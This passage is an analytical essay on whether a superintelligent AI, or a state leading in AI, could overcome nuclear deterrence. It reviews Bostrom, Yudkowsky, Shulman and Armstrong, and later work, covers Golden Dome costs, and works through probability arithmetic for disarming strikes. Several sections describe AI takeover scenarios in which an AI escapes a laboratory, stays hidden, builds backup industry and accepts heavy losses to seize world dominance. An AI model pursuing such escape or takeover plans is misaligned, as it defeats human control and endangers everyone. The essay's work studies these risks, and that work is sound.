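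In his scenario the AI avoids this problem because the technology behind its weapons can also build its infrastructure. With working molecular factories it could rebuild almost anything from sunlight and dirt, and a few hundred nuclear explosions might be only a nuisance. Without the factories, it would depend on the civilization it was about to destroy. The backup argument is therefore plausible for a digital society with its own robot industry, the kind of world Bostrom has in mind on page 177, but much weaker for an AI that has just escaped from a laboratory.

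A reader of the forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggested a stronger version of the argument: an AI could accept losing 99 per cent of its own side as long as it destroyed all of the enemy's, because the remaining 1 per cent could rebuild without opposition. Recovering from 1 per cent takes between six and seven doublings. If a robot economy doubled every year, as in Binder's more optimistic cases, the AI would recover in about seven years.

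An AI could rebuild from the surviving 1 per cent if it included some of every kind of equipment needed, but not if it included ten thousand robots and nothing that can make a motor. An AI planning to recover from a nuclear strike would therefore have to scatter complete sets of industries around the world beforehand, and its opponents would have a good chance of noticing.

### States cannot restore their dead

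For a government, *L* remains enormous because nobody can restore a city's inhabitants from a backup. If its leaders think losing their cities would be a hundred times as bad as dominating the world would be good, an attack makes sense only if *q* is below 1 per cent. They also have to trust that estimate even though nobody has used the weapon against a real opponent.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* made a similar point in reply to the reader, describing it as the "size" of a decisive strategic advantage. An agent that can rebuild itself and cares mainly about the distant future is willing to attack with only a fairly small lead, while a state that values its civilians needs a lead large enough to win with almost no losses. The author doubted that a democratic United States would try to overpower China with new weapons unless it was practically certain of avoiding a catastrophic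 response.

A dictatorship might accept more risk, but the author also saw a danger in other states. Governments protect their citizens partly because they need them to work and fight. Once machines did both, leaders safe in bunkers might worry less about everyone else. The author expected this to make them bolder in negotiations, and thought it was less likely to make them start a nuclear war in the hope of winning.

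That would make *L* smaller for a state without making its people replaceable. This disturbing possibility requires automated industry and a government that has largely stopped caring about its own population. Few governments fit that description today, and those that come closest still have capitals and palaces that their leaders would not want to lose.

### Does a decisive advantage include disarmament by definition?

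A defender of Bostrom could also say that he didn't need to mention nuclear forces. A decisive strategic advantage is by definition enough to dominate the world, so a leader doesn't have one if a rival's missiles could still prevent that. Whenever Bostrom writes about a leader with such an advantage, he is already assuming that it has dealt with the missiles.

This is a fair reading of the term, but it makes his claim that the first superintelligence project would probably have such an advantage (p. 95) much harder to support. If the advantage means being able to overcome nine nuclear arsenals, he needs evidence about those arsenals. The evidence in his chapter 5 is mostly about how quickly AI might improve and how far rivals might lag behind, so it could show that the leader would be far ahead but not that it could disarm any nuclear state.

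The definition also leaves out the winner's losses. A country that lost thirty cities and then ruled the rest of the world would have achieved complete domination, and so must have had a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom seems to accept this. He thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in the late 1940s, but that using it for conquest would have brought terrible losses. He therefore has to add the button as a further assumption.

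An AI that cared only about the final result might accept any advantage that met the definition. A government would also care how many of its cities survived. An opponent's nuclear arsenal could therefore deter the government but not the AI, even if both had the same weapons and the same chance of winning.

### Yudkowsky and Shulman

The two earlier writers closest to Bostrom on this subject treat nuclear weapons quite differently. Yudkowsky (2008) gives nuclear forces no part in his molecular manufacturing scenario, but he uses Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, from 1942, to illustrate self-improvement. A chain reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes, on average, slightly less than one more to split, and it grows if each causes slightly more than one. He thinks an AI's improvements to itself could cross a similar threshold.

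He argues that an AI with molecular manufacturing would make armies irrelevant. It would not need robot soldiers or blackmail, because it could rearrange matter however it liked, and it would act so quickly that people would lose before they had decided what to do. If it were that fast, nuclear missiles would be useless, because somebody has to decide to launch them and even the fastest take many minutes to reach a distant target.

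Before that, Yudkowsky's AI spends about a week getting parts by post and having them mixed. Nuclear forces or a fire in the right laboratory could destroy it at any time during that week. It survives because nobody knows it is there. Much like Bostrom's AI, it gets past nuclear weapons through secrecy followed by overwhelming speed, and it also depends on molecular manufacturing.

In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) makes nuclear weapons a central comparison, treating them as something for governments to regulate. Several writers had called for rules to slow down AI and allow more time to make it safe. Others replied that competition between countries would defeat any such rules, and some cited the failure of efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman looks at how intelligent software differs from the nuclear case, not at how an AI would defeat a nuclear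 power.

He took up that question two years later in an extended abstract with Stuart Armstrong. Shulman and Armstrong accept that nuclear weapons can offset a small lead. A state slightly behind in military drones, for example, can use older weapons, including nuclear ones, to deter an attack. They think nuclear deterrence is stable enough for existing nuclear states to tolerate a new one. An intelligence explosion would be different, because a lead of many technological generations might let a country "safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals".

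This is the most direct statement of the claim in the early literature discussed here, but it is cautious because it only compares two probabilities. Shulman and Armstrong write that a gap of many generations is "much more probable" to allow disarmament than a single generation is to be decisive over the one before. If, to use invented numbers, a single generation had one chance in a thousand of being decisive and a gap of many generations had one chance in twenty of allowing disarmament, the statement would be true, but the leader would still probably fail.

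They also expect the leader to secure its monopoly with far fewer lives lost and resources used than the United States would have needed to keep its nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s. Bostrom later made a similar assumption with the button. Part of their case for an international agreement depends on this expectation, since they argue that states should fear a rival's AI more than they fear a new nuclear power. If disarming a nuclear state remained difficult even after an intelligence explosion, some of that argument would fail, though not the part about AI causing a catastrophe by accident.

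They don't describe a weapon that could do the disarming, or estimate how long it would take to build one.

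## Later attempts to answer the nuclear question

Since 2024, several writers have treated nuclear forces as an obstacle that a superintelligence must overcome before its owner can dominate the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner claimed in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would give a military advantage that is decisive even against nuclear deterrents. As Goldstein and Salib (2025) summarise his view in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, superintelligent AIs would use sensors to find an adversary's nuclear weapons, and billions of tiny autonomous drones would disable them.

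This is progress, since Shulman and Armstrong named no weapon, but it leaves unexplained most of how a research lead becomes military dominance. A billion drones would take more than 200 years to build at the rate Ukraine planned for 2025. Flying drones also can't reach a submerged submarine, so the attacker would need a second kind of machine, and both kinds would have to arrive unnoticed. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to expand production enormously, which might supply the drones, but the attacker would then have to wait for the factories.

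Goldstein and Salib aren't sure he is right. They point out that nuclear weapons and their missiles can work with 1950s technology and aren't connected to any network, so an AI can't hack them directly. The systems that transmit launch orders may be easier to attack.

### Two conditions and two kinds of dominance

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give two conditions that would have to hold for the first state with superintelligence to gain a decisive military advantage over the others. The state's military capability would have to improve extremely quickly or in one jump, because other states could keep up with a gradual improvement or interfere with it. The AI would also have to undermine existing deterrents, above all a nuclear state's ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

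Both conditions are necessary. A superintelligence that gave its owner unbeatable tanks within a month would meet the first but not the second. One that needed thirty years to fill the oceans with sensors might eventually find every submarine, but its owner's rivals would have had that long to respond. Katzke and Futerman assume that both conditions hold without arguing for them. They aim to show that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous even on the racers' own assumptions, so their paper is not evidence that an AI could disarm anyone.

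Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the state's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

Their examples of weapons for subnuclear dominance include advanced drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. For a strategic monopoly, they suggest ways to find every submarine and mobile launcher, and a missile shield that stops any retaliation. They don't say how long any of these would take to build.

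The line between the two levels also depends on the victim. A government whose power grid, banks and hospitals had all just failed might well consider using nuclear weapons. American policy in 2018 explicitly allowed for a nuclear response to a severe non-nuclear attack on infrastructure. A cyberattack on that scale would therefore give the victim a strong reason to use its nuclear weapons, which would still be in working order.

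### Six requirements for a disarming strike

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes in more detail what a disarming strike would involve. It lists six requirements that the attacker must meet at the same time. The possible responses in the last column come partly from Pimpale and partly from other writers.

| Requirement | What the attacker needs | How a rival could respond |
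|---|---|---|
| Prevent launch on warning | Very fast missiles, or a way to confuse early warning | A higher state of alert, launch authority at lower levels |
| Destroy submarines | Continuous tracking of every one, with weapons close by | Decoys, jamming, patrols in defended waters |
| Destroy mobile launchers | Current positions of every truck | Decoys, netting, faster driving, attacks on satellites |
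| Destroy silos | Almost direct hits, ideally with nuclear warheads | More silos, or launching before the warheads land |
| Stop surviving missiles | Large numbers of interceptors | More missiles, decoy warheads, other means of delivery |
| Overcome the nuclear taboo | Leaders willing to order the attack | Very little, since it depends on the attacker's own politics |

If an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of the six requirements, and the chances were independent, it would meet all six only about 53 per cent of the time. The requirements overlap, though. The same radar satellites could look for both submarines and trucks, and good missile defence would make up for a few launchers the attacker missed.

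No weapon can remove the nuclear taboo, but Pimpale thinks greater accuracy could weaken it. He cites 2017 research by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, which found that modern missiles are far more accurate than Cold War ones. With even better accuracy, an attacker could use small warheads that produce little fallout, and Pimpale estimates that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. A president would still have to order the largest nuclear attack in history, trusting that there would be no retaliation.

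### The cost of each extra missile

Pimpale argues that these requirements have protected nuclear states because meeting them costs too much, not because it is physically impossible. He expects AI to change this by making weapons cheaper for whoever leads, and he measures the effect with a quantity from Cold War debates about missile defence:

cost-exchange ratio = cost of neutralizing one more weapon ÷ cost of that weapon

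In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. The ratio is ten, so an attacker can overwhelm the defender's shield by building more missiles. If AI cut the price of the defender's interceptor to $100,000 while the attacker's missile still cost $1 million, the ratio would be 0.1 and the defender would have the advantage.

That example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper. Pimpale forecasts only that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would bring the ratio down to one. Neither side would then gain from the exchange.

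His evidence for a large fall comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 or 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent is the direct cost of what they sell, including materials and technicians.

If AI did all the research and administration at no cost, the total cost would fall to between 31 and 51 per cent of today's level, making the products two to three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, AI would also have to cut the direct costs to between a third and a fifth of their current level.

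Pimpale gives a reason to think AI could lower costs. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the price covers design and testing, spread over very few units. But a factory making thousands of identical interceptors already spreads those costs widely, so AI would save less on each one.

### Submarines and trucks

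Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, have argued in *Foreign Affairs* that nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. They explained their case at length in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They consider much the same methods as Pimpale but pay more attention to what the other side would do.

Pimpale suggests that an attacker could look for submarines from space. In some conditions, radar can detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. He writes that laser pulses could reveal even a stationary submarine in the top 200 metres of water, but only in clear weather. Neither method can track a submarine continuously, so the attacker would also need underwater drones to trail each one. Today's drones have difficulty operating autonomously, but he expects AI research to solve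 this problem.

The oceans cover about 360 million square kilometres. If each drone could watch a circle with a radius of ten kilometres, full coverage would take more than a million drones. The attacker would need far fewer if it could detect each submarine leaving port and follow it. But every drone would then have to keep track of its submarine without running out of power, and Winter-Levy says that most underwater drones have little endurance and can communicate covertly only over limited distances.

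An attacker could test the system on its own submarines, but a rival's would sound different and might use unfamiliar tricks. The rival could jam signals or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China could also keep their submarines close to home, where they are easier to protect. Winter-Levy cites an assessment by Tom Stefanick that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable for at least another twenty years.

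The seeker has sometimes had the advantage, though. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But according to Winter-Levy, the Navy was never able to destroy all the Soviet forces at once.

With mobile launchers, the difficulty is that information goes out of date. If a truck can drive at speed *v* and the attacker last saw it a time *t* ago, the truck could be anywhere within an area of

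π(vt)²

A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres after half an hour, but only 310 after ten minutes. Faster analysis of satellite images therefore helps the attacker a great deal, and AI is well suited to it. However, doubling the truck's speed makes the area four times as large and takes no advanced technology. Lalwani mentions other cheap responses, such as building decoys and hanging netting over roads. In a crisis, the defender could also shoot down satellites to create gaps in coverage.

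Rivals would see hundreds of new satellites or drones well before the network was complete. But Winter-Levy points out that a state could secretly use AI to analyze intelligence it already collects. If the AI could find every truck in existing images, the state would have to build and deploy almost nothing, and rivals might not know they had to respond. This is probably the fastest way anyone has proposed to turn a research lead into military dominance in the nuclear case. The state would still need missiles that could hit the trucks in time, and a reason to believe the AI hadn't missed any.

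### Cutting off the order to fire

An attacker could also try to block the launch order instead of destroying the missiles. The American command network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Some nuclear command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, where they could survive a direct hit. AI can't do much to help an attacker destroy bunkers that deep, so Winter-Levy thinks it would matter most in cyberattacks on the network.

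Pimpale considers it unlikely that an AI could hack early-warning systems outright. He thinks it could still find flaws that help an attacker confuse or delay these systems, and points to the skill of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model at discovering vulnerabilities. Even a short delay could let the attacker's missiles arrive before anyone decided to fire back.

This method needs little construction but is very hard to test. If the attacker tested its malware on the real network and the victim noticed, the victim might think a nuclear war had begun. The attacker would have to practise on a copy, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of one of the best-guarded systems in the world. The attacker would also need to keep its access until the day of the attack, and every month of waiting increases the chance of discovery.

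A threatened country could give more officers the authority to launch. Goldstein and Salib also describe "dead hand" systems that would fire automatically unless someone regularly sent a coded signal. An attacker who cut communications would then cause the launch they wanted to prevent. Such a system would also make an accidental nuclear war more likely, because a broken transmitter could trigger a launch.

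### Four survivors out of 400

Suppose a rival has 400 nuclear launchers and an attacker has a chance *p* of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, 400 × (1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*^400.

| Success on each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 4 | 1.8% |
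| 99.9% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 99.99% | 0.04 | 96% |

An attack with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher would be remarkable by ordinary military standards, but it would almost certainly leave the rival with something to fire. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying every launcher, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9975 per cent on each one. It would also matter which launchers survived, because a truck might carry one missile, while Winter-Levy puts a submarine's load at up to 200 warheads.

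Failures aren't always independent. Suppose the attack has a 1 per cent chance of failing completely, perhaps because a new kind of decoy fools the targeting software everywhere, and otherwise works perfectly. The success rate on each launcher is still 99 per cent, and the average number of survivors is still four. But the attacker now has a 99 per cent chance of destroying all 400 launchers and a 1 per cent chance of destroying none, in which case it faces retaliation from all of them.

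A shared fault can also occur alongside independent ones. Suppose the attacker has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each launcher but has overlooked a 2 per cent chance of a fault that would leave them all intact. The chance of a perfect strike falls only from 67 to 66 per cent, but the average number of surviving launchers rises from 0.4 to 8.4.

Aiming more weapons at each target doesn't help if the software sends all of them to the wrong place. The attacker would have to find the shared fault in advance, without being able to rehearse against the rival's real forces. If its government could accept only a 1 per cent chance of retaliation, a single mistaken assumption about decoys might be enough to reach that limit. Lalwani doubts that a president who was told an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would simply believe it.

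Some strategists don't think a first strike has to be perfect. Winter-Levy contrasts the dominant academic view, that losing even a few cities makes victory meaningless, with a "damage limitation" approach that has long been part of American policy and treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. A leader who took the second view might be tempted by a strike that left an average of four surviving weapons, especially with a missile shield to intercept them.

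### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered the Golden Dome missile shield in January 2025. Its stated purpose is to protect the United States from attack, but a shield that can stop a first strike could also intercept the missiles a rival had left after an American first strike. Golden Dome's cost figures are the best public guide to what that part of a disarming strike would cost.

The programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. He gave new details of the schedule on 17 September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). By 2028 the Pentagon plans to connect existing systems into a defence against countries such as North Korea and against surprise attacks on American leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, is to add technology that isn't ready yet, including directed-energy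 weapons. Companies competing to build interceptors in space are due to start flight tests in 2027.

This is much less than Trump asked for, since his order covered every kind of missile attack, including Russian and Chinese ones. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares cost estimates for Congress, estimated that a system broadly matching the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein replied, in NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), that outside analysts just multiply the price of older systems. But the Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on its design, so outsiders can't check his lower figure.

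Most of CBO's total pays for interceptors in orbit. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the report at length. CBO assumed 7,800 interceptors, which could engage only ten missiles at once. They would have to hit a missile during the three to five minutes its engines burn, and satellites low enough to do that can't stay above one place. To keep 20 within reach of a launch site, two for each missile, the United States would therefore need thousands more elsewhere around the earth.

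The interceptors would also last only about five years, because the thin air at that height drags them down. The number in orbit could therefore never exceed about five years' production. A factory that built 500 a year could keep no more than 2,500 in orbit. To maintain 7,800, the United States would have to replace nearly 1,600 every year at an average of $22 million each.

If the number of interceptors grew in proportion to the number of missiles, a larger shield would need the following.

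| Missiles engaged at once | Interceptors in orbit | Replacements a year | Yearly cost at $22 million each | At a tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,800 | 1,560 | $34 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 100 | 78,000 | 15,600 | $343 billion | $34 billion |
| 400 | 312,000 | 62,400 | $1.4 trillion | $137 billion |

The last column supports Pimpale. If AI made interceptors ten times cheaper, a shield against 400 missiles would cost about twice the $68 billion that Trump requested for other missile defence in 2027, a large sum but one the United States could afford. Cheaper rockets alone wouldn't be enough, because CBO already assumes a low launch price and launches make up less than 5 per cent of the cost.

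But the rival could build more missiles. On CBO's figures, the space interceptors cost about $74 billion over 20 years for each missile they can engage. If the rival could add a missile for $200 million, the defender would spend about 370 times as much as the rival for each added missile. Even if interceptor prices fell tenfold, it would spend 37 times as much. The ratio would be lower if the rival launched from widely separated places, since more of the satellites would be in range, but it would have to fall a long way before the two sides' costs were equal.

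A shield would work much better after a disarming strike, because it would have fewer missiles to stop. Suppose that each interceptor works 80 per cent of the time and two go after each missile, so that 4 per cent of missiles get through. If the strike had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of the 400 launchers, and each survivor fired one missile, the chance that no missile got through would be (1 − 0.01 × 0.04)^400, or about 85 per cent. Without the shield it would be 1.8 per cent. A system that Russia or China could easily overwhelm today might therefore be quite effective against whatever forces they had left after a strike.

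The calculation holds only if the surviving launchers are trucks or silos. One Russian Borei-class submarine carries 16 missiles, more than the interceptors in CBO's analysis could engage at once. Decoy warheads could also fool other layers of the shield, and a shared software fault could let every missile through.

A rival might also deliver nuclear weapons without ballistic missiles. Winter-Levy mentions Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian torpedo still in development, and bombs that a country could smuggle in beforehand. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a weaker state could threaten to cause a nuclear winter by setting off a hidden stockpile in a remote place. This is less convincing because in most nuclear-winter models the smoke that blocks the sun comes from burning cities, so explosions in a desert might not have that effect.

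Golden Dome also shows how long a shield can take to build, even when a government badly wants one. The US Air Force began studying interceptors in orbit in 1961, and FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes today's plan as more or less the Brilliant Pebbles project of 35 years ago. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*, Congress had provided about $22.9 billion by April 2026, roughly an eighth of Guetlein's estimate. The Senate majority leader indicated in September that a further $18 billion was unlikely to arrive.

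The contest to build the space interceptors has had difficulties too. In August, Guetlein announced that all 12 companies had passed the first ground tests. But at the end of November, Mint's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX out of key Golden Dome contest* reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and several others from parts of the competition for poor results in the first evaluation. UA.News' *SpaceX exits Golden Dome software competition in the US* adds that SpaceX lost only its place in the software contest and is still competing on hardware. In December, Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă* reported that Guetlein had said he wouldn't go ahead with the interceptors if they proved unaffordable.

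A superintelligence could help with the software and design, and perhaps lower the cost. Congress would still have to fund the satellites, and factories would have to build them faster than they fell out of orbit. Rivals could also count the satellites as they were launched.

### Does deterrence hold, or does it only buy time?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect the defender to keep its advantage because the attacker has to get everything right, while the defender only has to create doubt. Many of the defender's measures are cheap, and a country doesn't need the best AI to build decoys or drive its trucks faster. Nuclear states have strong reason to take such measures, since their survival may depend on them.

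They accept that this depends on speed. If AI produces military advantages faster than other states can adapt, there will be "windows" in which an arsenal is vulnerable. They don't rule out a takeoff over weeks or months, and say it could change their assessment. Even then, they expect governments to move much more slowly than the technology, because an untested attack on a nuclear power is an enormous gamble. That is a good argument about governments, but it has little force against an AI acting for itself, which has no public to persuade and may accept worse odds.

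Pimpale thinks building a larger arsenal would work only in the short term. The attacker would have to expand its own forces to match, but if AI kept making that expansion cheaper, each new silo would eventually cost the defender more than it cost the attacker to defeat it.

How long a rival can hold out by building more missiles depends on whether its costs are falling too. Suppose the cost-exchange ratio starts at ten, meaning the leader spends ten times as much to counter a missile as the rival spends to build it. If the leader's costs halve every year and the rival's stay the same, the ratio falls below one within four years, and building more missiles stops working. If the rival gets the same technology two years after the leader, its costs start halving too, the ratio stays at 2.5, and building more missiles keeps working indefinitely. On these invented numbers, the leader can counter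 missiles for less than the rival spends on them only if its lead in AI is longer than about three years and four months.

Whether defences can keep up with missiles also depends on how much each country can spend. Winter-Levy puts the American economy at about 15 times the size of Russia's. Even if defence cost ten times as much as the missiles it countered, the United States could answer a Russian missile programme that took 1 per cent of Russia's output with about 0.7 per cent of its own. China could keep up such a contest much longer than Russia.

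Smaller nuclear powers are in greater danger. Britain's nuclear force relies entirely on submarines and normally has one on patrol, so an attacker might need to find only that one and destroy the rest in port. A state with a large AI lead might be able to disarm Britain, Pakistan or North Korea years before it could safely attack Russia or China. To dominate the world, it would need to overcome all these states, and the others would be on alert after its first success.

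AI could also make deterrence more dangerous without causing it to fail. Pimpale expects governments that merely fear a rival's AI to enlarge their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning and leave themselves less time to decide. Winter-Levy adds that trucks carrying nuclear weapons have more accidents when driven faster, and that giving more officers launch authority makes an unauthorized launch more likely. He and Lalwani therefore don't see the survival of second-strike forces as entirely good news.

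A treaty limiting satellites, interceptors or military computing power could slow this down. Pimpale doubts that the leader would sign one, because only the country that was behind would gain. But the leader might have reason to sign if it feared that its frightened rival would launch by mistake.

### Leaving the arsenals alone

A state with superintelligence might instead try to outgrow its nuclear rivals and pressure them without attacking their missiles. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion didn't threaten America's existence. A state with far better conventional forces could win wars of this kind while every nuclear arsenal stayed intact. They argue that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its territory but could no longer police the world.

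Economic superiority alone doesn't seem to give a state much control over a nuclear rival. Winter-Levy puts the combined economic strength of the United States and South Korea at about a thousand times North Korea's, yet the two countries still can't make it do things it strongly opposes. In a nuclear confrontation, he says, the outcome depends less on strength than on which side cares more and will run the greater risk. A country defending its territory or its government usually cares more than one trying to gain influence.

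If an automated economy doubled every year, as in Binder's more optimistic cases, then in about ten years it could gain a thousandfold advantage over a rival that stood still. North Korea is an imperfect guide to what would happen next, because it has had Chinese support and can shell Seoul, and the United States has never put most of its economy into defeating it. A state a thousand times richer than its last nuclear rival could also spend heavily on submarine detectors and interceptors, and so might gradually neutralize the rival's arsenal without attacking it.

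The leader could also advance in steps too small to justify a nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten one over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A richer and better-armed state might take control of one sea lane, ally or market after another, and each time its rival would have to decide whether stopping it was worth losing its own cities. As long as the rival kept a second-strike capability, it could refuse to surrender its own territory. The leader might then control nearly everything else without achieving the complete world domination in Bostrom's definition.
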